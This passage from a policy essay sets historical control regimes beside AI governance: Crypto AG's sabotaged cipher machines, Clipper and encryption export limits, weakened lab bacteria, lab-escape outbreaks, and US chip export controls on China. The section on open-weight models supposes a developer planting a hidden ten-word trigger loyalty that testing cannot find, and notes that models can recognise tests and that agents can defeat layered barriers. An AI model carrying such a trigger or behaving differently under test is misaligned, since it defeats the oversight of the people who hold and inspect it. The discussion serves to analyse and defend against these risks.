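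Argentina became suspicious again after the Falklands War. Crypto AG sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician who secretly worked with the agencies. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably cracked an old voice scrambler but that their main machines were unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying the machines.

Switzerland was better placed to investigate, since Crypto AG was on its territory. In 1977 a former head of research at the company told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned it and weakened the machines it exported. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Swiss intelligence, military signals specialists wanted to examine a machine the company had sold abroad but could not get a suitable one until 1982. A year later they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, because the mismatch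 they had found between the circuit and the user manual could have come from sabotage or carelessness.

The police tried again in 1994, after Bühler went to the press. They questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any tampering, and the police could trace the ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. Swiss foreign intelligence had known who the owners were since the autumn of 1993, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign agencies behind the company. It also used its knowledge of the weak machines to read other countries' messages itself.

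The GPDel concluded that the ability to check a cipher machine is inseparable from the ability to break one. Swiss specialists found and repaired weaknesses in several types of machine, helped by what their intelligence service had learned. Governments without good codebreakers had to trust the seller, and their messages were the easiest to read.

Academic research eventually made this kind of sabotage harder. By the late 1980s, university mathematicians were publishing so much about encryption that the NSA struggled to design weak ciphers that would survive their scrutiny. Encryption was also moving from special machines into software, which could be produced without a factory like the one in Switzerland.

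### The American attempt to hold back strong encryption

The United States also tried to control encryption openly. It put encryption on the same export list as weapons, so until late 1996 companies needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. They could usually get permission only for weak products with 40-bit keys.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to try 100 billion keys an hour and found the right one in three and a half hours. At that speed, finding a 128-bit key, the kind Americans could buy at home, would take about 2 × 10²³ years on average. This time, foreign customers could know they were getting weaker encryption.

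At home, the government worried that encryption would make wiretaps useless. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), dated 16 April, announced the Clinton administration's voluntary programme to protect telephone calls while still letting the police listen to them. The programme used key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a spare key and hands it over only when the law requires it.

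*The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993) describes the design, in which each telephone would contain a tamper-proof chip called Clipper, and two agencies would each hold part of the chip's secret key. Suppose one agency has a random string of bits *A*, the other has *B*, and the key is *A* ⊕ *B*. A thief who steals only *A* learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is still equally likely.

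For each call, the two telephones would agree on a temporary key. The chip would also transmit its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the chip's own key. Police with a court order could record the call, use the serial number to request both parts of the chip's key from the agencies, rebuild that key and unlock the conversation.

The administration argued in the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) that encryption used to protect business secrets could also help terrorists and drug dealers. It left private companies and citizens free to use other encryption. But the White House (1993) told the Attorney General to buy encryption devices with money from the Justice Department's asset forfeiture fund, presumably to help create a market for them.

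The day after the announcement, Banisar (1993) reported in *CPSR Statement on White House Plan* that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, wanted the government to publish the technical details. The NSA had designed Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. The government let five outside experts, including Denning, examine it. They found no weakness, but everyone else had to trust their findings.

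Companies doubted that foreign customers would buy telephones that the American government could unlock. A special chip also cost more than software. Critics feared that thieves or corrupt officials would try to get the stored keys, and pointed out that criminals could choose other products.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the escrow. A receiving chip checked that a call included the data the police would need, but the check relied on a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try made-up data until some passed, then make a call that the police could not unlock. But nobody has publicly found a practical way to break the full Skipjack cipher, which the NSA published in 1998, two years after the Clipper programme ended.

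The export limits had a different problem, because people could copy software. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press published a book of PGP's source code, the instructions that programmers write and read. The export rules did not cover printed books, so people abroad could buy the book and scan the code into a computer.

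Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish his encryption program, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The judges did not decide that all software was speech, but they reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion without giving authors enough chance of a prompt court review.

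The ruling did not last as a precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges. The government changed the export rules before that could happen. From January 2000, companies could export consumer encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. Anyone could publish encryption source code online after notifying the government.

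The export limits did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products abroad for most of the 1990s. But in 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the short keys that companies had introduced to comply with those limits.

In October 2000 the American government chose a new standard cipher after a public contest in which cryptographers around the world tried to break 15 candidates. Two Belgians designed the winner. An American agency that uses it does not have to trust Belgium, because the design is public and anyone can write and check their own version. People who can examine the system they hold need to worry much less about who designed it.

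### Whether the holder can examine and copy a model

Crypto AG's customers could not examine their machines well enough to find deliberate weaknesses, and most could not build good machines of their own. Users of published encryption software could examine it and make unlimited copies. An open-weight AI model is as easy to copy as that software but, in practice, even harder to examine than Crypto AG's machines.

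A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable disk. If its developer publishes it, an export rule can't bring it back, just as it couldn't bring back PGP. But PGP ran on a home computer, and the largest models need expensive specialised chips, so the owners of data centres keep some power over who can use a copy. They have much less power over who can use small models.

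A developer that keeps its weights secret and sells access through a service avoids this problem unless someone steals them, although a competitor may still train a similar model. The government could also try to stop an American developer from publishing weights. It is unclear whether the reasoning in Bernstein's case would protect the developer, because nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read source code.

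Someone who downloads an open-weight model has every number in it and no sealed chip to open. This should be an advantage over Crypto AG's customers, but the holder still has to rely mostly on tests. Suppose a dishonest developer trains a model to serve somebody else whenever it receives a particular ten-word sequence, a version of the secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned about. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible sequences. An inspector who tried a million every second would test about 3 × 10¹³ in a year.

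The holder of an open-weight model can retrain it without asking the developer, whereas Egypt had to ask Crypto AG for a better cipher. Retraining might happen to remove a hidden loyalty, but a holder who does not know what is wrong with the model will find it hard to tell whether the problem is fixed.

The comparison between AI and encryption is weakest in what can be proved. A cipher has one narrow job that mathematicians can define, which is to keep anyone without the key from learning anything about the message. A specialist can therefore prove that a design is flawed. Jürg Spörndli, an engineer at Crypto AG, showed in 1979 that 100 characters of a known message were enough to break one of the company's main models. Mathematicians can also prove that some designs are sound. If the key is truly random, as long as the message and never reused, no amount of computing power will reveal the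 message. Most everyday ciphers have no such proof, but cryptographers can prove that they resist particular attacks and then spend years trying others.

Nobody has a comparably exact definition of good behaviour for a general-purpose AI model, or can yet prove that a large one will behave well. A harmful answer proves that the model can give such answers, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended them or what else the model might do.

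This uncertainty also limits the designer's control. The NSA knew exactly which weakness it had put into a machine and could rely on it in every copy. An AI developer who tried to train a secret loyalty into a model would have to test whether the training had worked.

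## Engineered microbes: containing the laboratory and weakening the organism

Unlike bombs and cipher machines, microbes can escape and make copies of themselves. They can leave a laboratory through a vent or in somebody's lungs, and some then spread from person to person. Biologists guard against this in two ways. Physical containment keeps the organism inside with sealed rooms, filters and careful habits. Biological containment changes the organism so that it can't survive or spread if it gets out.

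### Asilomar and the rules of 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, calling the result recombinant DNA. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut, and some of them worried about what would happen if an altered strain escaped. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists (Congressional Research Service, 1982) met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause.

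Scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed that most work on recombinant DNA could go ahead with safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, considered biological barriers the most significant way to limit its spread, and physical containment "an additional factor of safety". A biological barrier combined a host bacterium too delicate to live in nature with a vector, the piece of DNA that carries new genes into the host, that could not grow in other bacteria. Without that limit on the vector, a dying host might pass the new genes to a hardier bacterium.

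The scientists matched both kinds of containment to the estimated risk of an experiment.

| Risk | Physical precautions added at this level | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff-only access, cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
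| Moderate | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure lower than outside | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

A safer host could partly make up for a simpler laboratory. For instance, biologists could move some work with virus DNA from moderate-risk to low-risk rooms once safer hosts existed. Other experiments, such as copying toxin genes, seemed too dangerous to do with the hosts and laboratories of the time.

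The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and hosts from EK1 to EK3, and specified which combinations of the two an experiment needed. At first they applied only to researchers whom NIH supported.

Combining the two kinds of protection helps because both must then fail for an accident to happen. Suppose a litre of culture contains 10¹² bacteria and one in a million escapes from the laboratory alive, so that a million get out. If only one in 100 million of those can survive outside, the expected number of survivors is 10¹² × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 0.01. This assumes that the two failures are unrelated, and would be far too optimistic if, for example, a careless technician had grown an ordinary strain by mistake.

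### Chi-1776

The microbiologist Roy Curtiss built the best-known weakened host, chi-1776, from a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. Chi-1776 can't make diaminopimelic acid, which *E. coli* needs for its cell wall. If the culture lacks the acid, the bacterium keeps growing but can't strengthen its wall, and eventually bursts.

This dependence comes from more than one genetic defect. According to the strain collection CGSC, a close ancestor of chi-1776 has a faulty gene that makes it need added diaminopimelic acid even in a rich broth. The ancestor also lacks another gene that *E. coli* uses to make the acid. A chance mutation may repair a faulty gene but is very unlikely to restore a missing one.

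Curtiss added other weaknesses in case the bacterium found the acid somewhere. Chi-1776 also needs a supply of thymine, a component of DNA, and is sensitive to ultraviolet light, detergents, many antibiotics and the bile salts in the intestine. *DSM 3804*, from the German culture collection DSMZ, lists it as a "safety host" and recommends growing it at 30°C, well below body temperature.

As Curtiss wanted, the strain did not colonise the intestines of mammals. But no single weakness was completely reliable. Between one in ten million and one in a billion of the bacteria regained their resistance to bile salts, so a litre containing 10¹² bacteria might include between 1,000 and 100,000 resistant ones. Those would still have burst without diaminopimelic acid. Some researchers also worried that the first animal tests had been too easy to pass, because an ordinary gut is full of competing bacteria.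 Chi-1776 might have survived better in a patient whose gut bacteria antibiotics had killed.

Chi-1776 was so delicate that it was difficult to grow. As recombinant DNA began to seem less dangerous than people had feared, NIH relaxed its rules and researchers went back to hardier strains. UC San Diego's *Escherichia coli Strains and NIH Guidelines* says that most work with K-12 strains is now exempt from the guidelines. Ordinary K-12 did not cause epidemics either, so chi-1776's good record is weak evidence that its extra safety features prevented any.

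### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet military owned Compound 19, a microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people. In April and May 1979, people in the south of the city fell ill with anthrax. Local doctors had laboratory confirmation of the disease by 11 April, but officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

Foreigners first heard of the outbreak in October, from a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany. American analysts then went back to satellite pictures from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had consulted, doubted that spores had escaped from the compound, and as late as 1988 he called the story about meat plausible.

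He changed his mind after taking a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the outbreak from an official list of 68 dead, interviews with families, gravestones and pathologists' notes. They removed three people from the list because their tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

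The team then worked out where 66 of these 77 patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had probably been in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km south from Compound 19. Fifty-five of them lived or worked in the strip, and the other five had attended military classes there that began on Monday 2 April. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday. Farther out on the same line, livestock died of anthrax in six villages up to 50 km away.

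A cloud of spores widens as it drifts, so it reaches more people with a smaller dose. Meselson and colleagues calculated that between 0.3 and 3 km from the source, the dose in the middle of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, while the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only four. This answers a Russian official's earlier objection that spores from Compound 19 should have killed many more people nearby than farther away.

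They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. American weapons experts thought the amount must have been pounds. People involved in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a vent filter.

Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, which limited the damage from this mistake. The Soviet state owned the building and the spores and could stop the work at any time, but this control could not help people who were already sick. Its power over the city let it hide the cause until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

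### Smallpox in Birmingham

Smallpox spreads from person to person. Vaccination had eliminated it from nature by 1978, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The University of Birmingham in England still kept the virus in a medical school laboratory. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked on the floor above.

Parker fell ill on 11 August 1978. One doctor prescribed an antibiotic, and another mistook her rash for a reaction to it. Nobody suspected smallpox until she was admitted to hospital on 24 August. The hospital sent fluid from her blisters to the region's smallpox diagnostic laboratory, the one below her studio. Its head, Henry Bedson, saw brick-shaped particles typical of pox viruses under the microscope. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered, and health workers prevented further cases by tracing and vaccinating Parker's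 contacts.

The 1978 outbreak followed earlier warnings. *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980) mentions a 1966 outbreak that affected 73 people. The first patient was probably a photographer in the same department. In 1973 two people died after smallpox escaped from a laboratory in London. A public inquiry then recommended stricter precautions for everyone who worked with the virus.

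Shooter's team suspected the Birmingham laboratory but could not establish how the virus had reached Parker. The government's safety agency prosecuted the university, and the magistrates dismissed the case. When the government published Shooter's findings in 1980, it described the route as unexplained.

In both cities, doctors discovered the failure when people became ill. An owner who inspects the doors and filters may learn that they work today, but an escape can leave no trace in the building.

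### American rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent American rules focus on which organisms nobody should make. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop paying for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a microbe more dangerous by giving it new properties. NIH suspended 40 projects that year.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the previous rules. It ends federal funding for work that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. An independent body will review borderline proposals. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

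The policy covers any harmful microbe, whereas earlier rules relied partly on lists. It does not prohibit privately funded work, although institutions that receive federal money must report it. Researchers may still design dangerous organisms on a computer, unless the project involves a foreign country or organisation that the government considers a threat.

Some scientists who want tighter control dislike the wording of the new rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, quoted in Huxiu's report on the rules (2026), thinks they could turn out either too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than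 risk banning useful research. Detailed guidance was due in mid-November, and the suspensions stay in force until both it and the review body are in place.

NIH also wants to replace the guidelines that began in 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from recombinant DNA to all biological hazards. Institutions would have to post every accident report on a public website, according to an NIH summary (2026). This would make it harder to conceal an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. It would help less in a case like Birmingham's, where the laboratory may not have known that it had anything to report.

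### Mirror life

The July policy also forbids federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many of life's molecules can take left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It might also be able to feed on nutrients that have no left or right form. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, warned that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and argued that nobody should create them.

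Huxiu reports that scientists disagree about a ban and that no government has enacted one. Individual mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and a broad ban might discourage that work. A narrower ban on whole mirror organisms would hold back little research for now, since nobody can build one. Waiting for better evidence is also riskier than usual, because the most convincing experiment would require making the mirror bacterium first.

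Building a mirror bacterium that depends on an artificial nutrient, a form of biological containment, would reduce the danger of an accident. But it would also teach people how to make mirror bacteria, and somebody else could then build one without the dependence.

### Bacteria and trained models

Physical containment resembles control over AI infrastructure. The owner decides who enters, what runs inside and when to stop it, but loses most of this power over anything that leaves. Biological containment resembles alignment, because it is a property of the organism and stays with every copy. But chi-1776 was safe because it was weak, not because it followed anyone's intentions, and an owner usually wants an AI system to be capable as well as safe.

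An AI model needs a computer to run, somewhat as the weakened microbe needs diaminopimelic acid. But this does little to restrict small models, which run on ordinary computers.

The safety features of chi-1776 were much easier to test than a model's alignment. Berg and colleagues insisted that scientists "rigorously test" weakened hosts before relying on them. A microbiologist can spread 300 million bacteria on plates without diaminopimelic acid and count the colonies that grow. If one bacterium in 100 million could survive, the chance of seeing no colonies would be (1 − 10⁻⁸)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so empty plates are good evidence that the true survival rate is lower. The microbiologist also knows which gene is missing and why its absence kills the cell.

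A developer could send a model 300 million requests and find no bad answer, but this would be weaker evidence about the next request than the plate tests provide about the bacteria, because the plates test one precisely defined condition, the absence of a nutrient, whereas a model's users can ask for almost anything. Nobody can point to a missing part of the model that makes bad behaviour impossible. Some models can also recognise a test, which a bacterium can't.

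Tests of bacteria have limits too. In 1975 Berg and colleagues admitted that little was known about how laboratory strains survived outside the laboratory, and a culture plate poorly reproduces conditions in a river or a sick person's gut.

Bacteria do not plan, and a mutation that restores their resistance to bile happens by chance. A large population can still get past a barrier this way, so Curtiss gave chi-1776 several independent weaknesses. Independent barriers are less reassuring against an AI agent that can study them, work out which to defeat first and use what it learns on the next, as the AI agents that broke into computers in 2026 showed.

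## American limits on chip exports to China

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI developers by limiting the chips they can buy. The American government can only stop companies from selling more chips. It doesn't own the chips or the data centres that use them, and it can't switch off a chip that has already reached China. The limits have an effect because the few firms that dominate the supply of advanced chips are in the United States or friendly countries.

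### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rules required a licence to sell chips to China if they were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. The rules also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

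In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for data exchange, which extended the limits to the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the computing speed of its H100 but plenty of fast memory. This made it poor for training models but quite good for running them.

The Biden administration issued a much broader rule in January 2025, days before it left office. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries had a limited allowance, and China had none. The rule also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule.

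The United States changed its policy on chip exports to China several times. It blocked Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, decided in July to allow it again, and in August agreed to take 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump approved sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100. Nvidia sent these chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve sales faster.

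Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had long argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. One reasonable argument for selling is that the United States can later cut off a country that relies on American chips and software, but not if that country has learned to make its own. However, the country's developers can train models while the sales continue, and they keep those models after the sales stop.

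On 16 November 2026 the US government tightened the rules again. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports that the new rules are meant to stop this use of overseas data centres.

The next day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the latest quarter. Washington had approved these exports, so the decision was at least formally Nvidia's. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) says the halt raises doubts about the licensing agreement between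 Washington and Beijing.

### Chips that report their location

Nvidia knows how many chips it sells to a company in Singapore, but it can't easily tell whether they stay there. In May 2025, members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. Each chip contains a secret key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that responds within *t* milliseconds is at most 100*t* km away. A chip in Singapore might respond to a server in the same city within two milliseconds, which would place it within 200 km. If a smuggler moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, the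 response would take at least 38 milliseconds, and the smuggler could lengthen that delay but not shorten it.

The smuggler could instead extract the key or keep the chip offline. Extracting a key from well-designed hardware is difficult, and if the chip stops responding, the seller at least has a reason to ask the customer where it is.

Some buyers may refuse chips that can be tracked or shut down remotely. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down, and Nvidia denied that it did. The question was reasonable given the history of Crypto AG.

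A location check also can't detect renting, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses over the internet is still where its owner says it is. Catching this use would require checking the customer's identity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs checks of this kind to enforce its existing rules and to learn how companies get around them.

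### What Huawei has built

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the centre's computing capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI.

They started with satellite pictures of the cooling equipment. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power a building can use. They left out one part of the site because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips, which run hot. Four other buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They concluded that three buildings were operating, partly because the pictures showed blurred fans and what looked like water vapour.

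Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate that Horinger held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, with a range of 3% to 12%.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces Horinger's growth from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and projects 141,000 in early 2028. The projected increase is about three-quarters in 18 months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the doubling time for new AI computing capacity at nine months. At that rate, worldwide sales of computing power would quadruple over the same 18 months.

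Horinger is only one site, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres probably match or slightly exceed it. The shortage also appears in total production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, with export controls holding back its most important ways of catching up.

Memory is one of the main obstacles to Chinese AI chip production, because the chips need stacks of very fast memory and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two 2028 figures suggests that if Huawei had only Chinese memory, the total computing power of its chips would be about 1%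 of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China produced would raise this to only about 11%.

Legal sales of American chips were large compared with these numbers. If an H200 cost about $30,000, the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in China in one quarter paid for 80,000 chips, or roughly another Horinger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, equal to 37 Horingers, China could not produce that much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

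### How Chinese developers keep up

Huawei's chips have become good enough for some important work. In December 2026, DeepSeek reported that its V4.1 Flash model was already serving substantial live traffic on Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training a model is harder than running one because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly.

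Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. This may be changing, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers are beginning to train on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 of them, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

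Renting has probably mattered more. In October 2026 the Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put the foreign computing power that China used remotely at about a million H100-equivalents. This is about twelve times Horinger's computing power, and more than that of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March. The same forecast put the figure at 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it predates the November rules. The effect of those rules will depend on whether data-centre owners can tell who their customers really are.

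Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China on the same day.

Chinese developers have also trained their models on answers from American models, a technique called distillation. It requires access to the American model, which that model's developer can try to block, but no restricted chips. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes smuggling, renting and distillation as the three ways of getting American technology that kept China's developers close to the frontier. The US government and American AI companies moved against all three in November.

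Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the shortage of chips might suggest. Parekh puts the American lead at three to six months, stretching to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, also reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai and the best open-weight model it tested, performed as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier.

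### Why the same result needs fewer chips each year

Better training methods let developers reach the same level of capability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale to measure how quickly this happens. They then related each model's capability, *C*, to the number of operations used to train it, *F*:

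*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much a developer gains from more computing, and *b* is the quality of its methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average estimate of 0.168 for *k*. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

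At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The estimate is very uncertain, because *k* differed between the three model families that Ho and colleagues used. They gave a range from no improvement to a 50-fold gain each year. The rate may also depend on model size, but they did not have enough data to test this.

The table uses their central estimates for two of the model families and the overall figure. The last column shows how long better methods would take to make up for having one-fourteenth as much computing power, as Horinger does compared with Colossus 2.

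| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after two years | Time to make up for a 14-fold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 23 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 18 months |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 11 months |

This assumes that Chinese developers learn the better methods as soon as American ones do. Even then, a sixfold gain gives a delay of 18 months, about twice the largest estimate of China's actual lag. Renting, smuggling and distillation could explain part of the difference. It may also arise partly because training one good model doesn't require a whole data centre the size of Colossus 2 for several months.

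Horinger's chips can perform up to 1.6 × 10²⁰ simple operations a second. If a developer had the whole site and achieved 30% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 24 days. At the higher numerical precision that developers often use in training, it might take seven weeks. Huawei has other customers and is unlikely to give one developer the entire site, but the run is possible.

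Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training compute of any notable model, at 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. On the same assumptions as the 24-day run, a training run of that size would take Horinger about seven and a half months and Colossus 2 about 16 days. Export controls can therefore keep a rival from matching the largest training runs for years while doing less and less to keep it from any particular capability. If a government is worried about a specific danger, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the controls only delay that danger.

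### Small training runs and large research budgets

Anthropic's models show how far a developer can get without the largest training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that outside estimates of training compute had usually been too high, and that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities.

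Some of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning after pre-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

Kaplan's disclosure is a problem for rules based on the size of a training run. The January 2025 rule would have covered models with unpublished weights that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models of 2026 would have fallen below that threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. A reply pointed out that because the disclosure covered only "most" models, Anthropic's largest ones could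 have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to try many ideas to find the few that work, and each trial needs chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in its latest quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money pays for serving customers.

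Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a rough model in which the speed of progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A country with equally productive researchers but a tenth of another country's compute for experiments would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the other's speed. To keep up, it would need about 6.6 times as much research labour. AI systems can now supply some of that labour, but running them also takes chips.

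A chip shortage may hurt China's ability to discover new AI methods more than its ability to use them. Its developers can still learn a great deal from published papers, employees who change jobs and American models. The shortage would matter more if American companies kept their methods secret.

### What a shortage of chips cannot change

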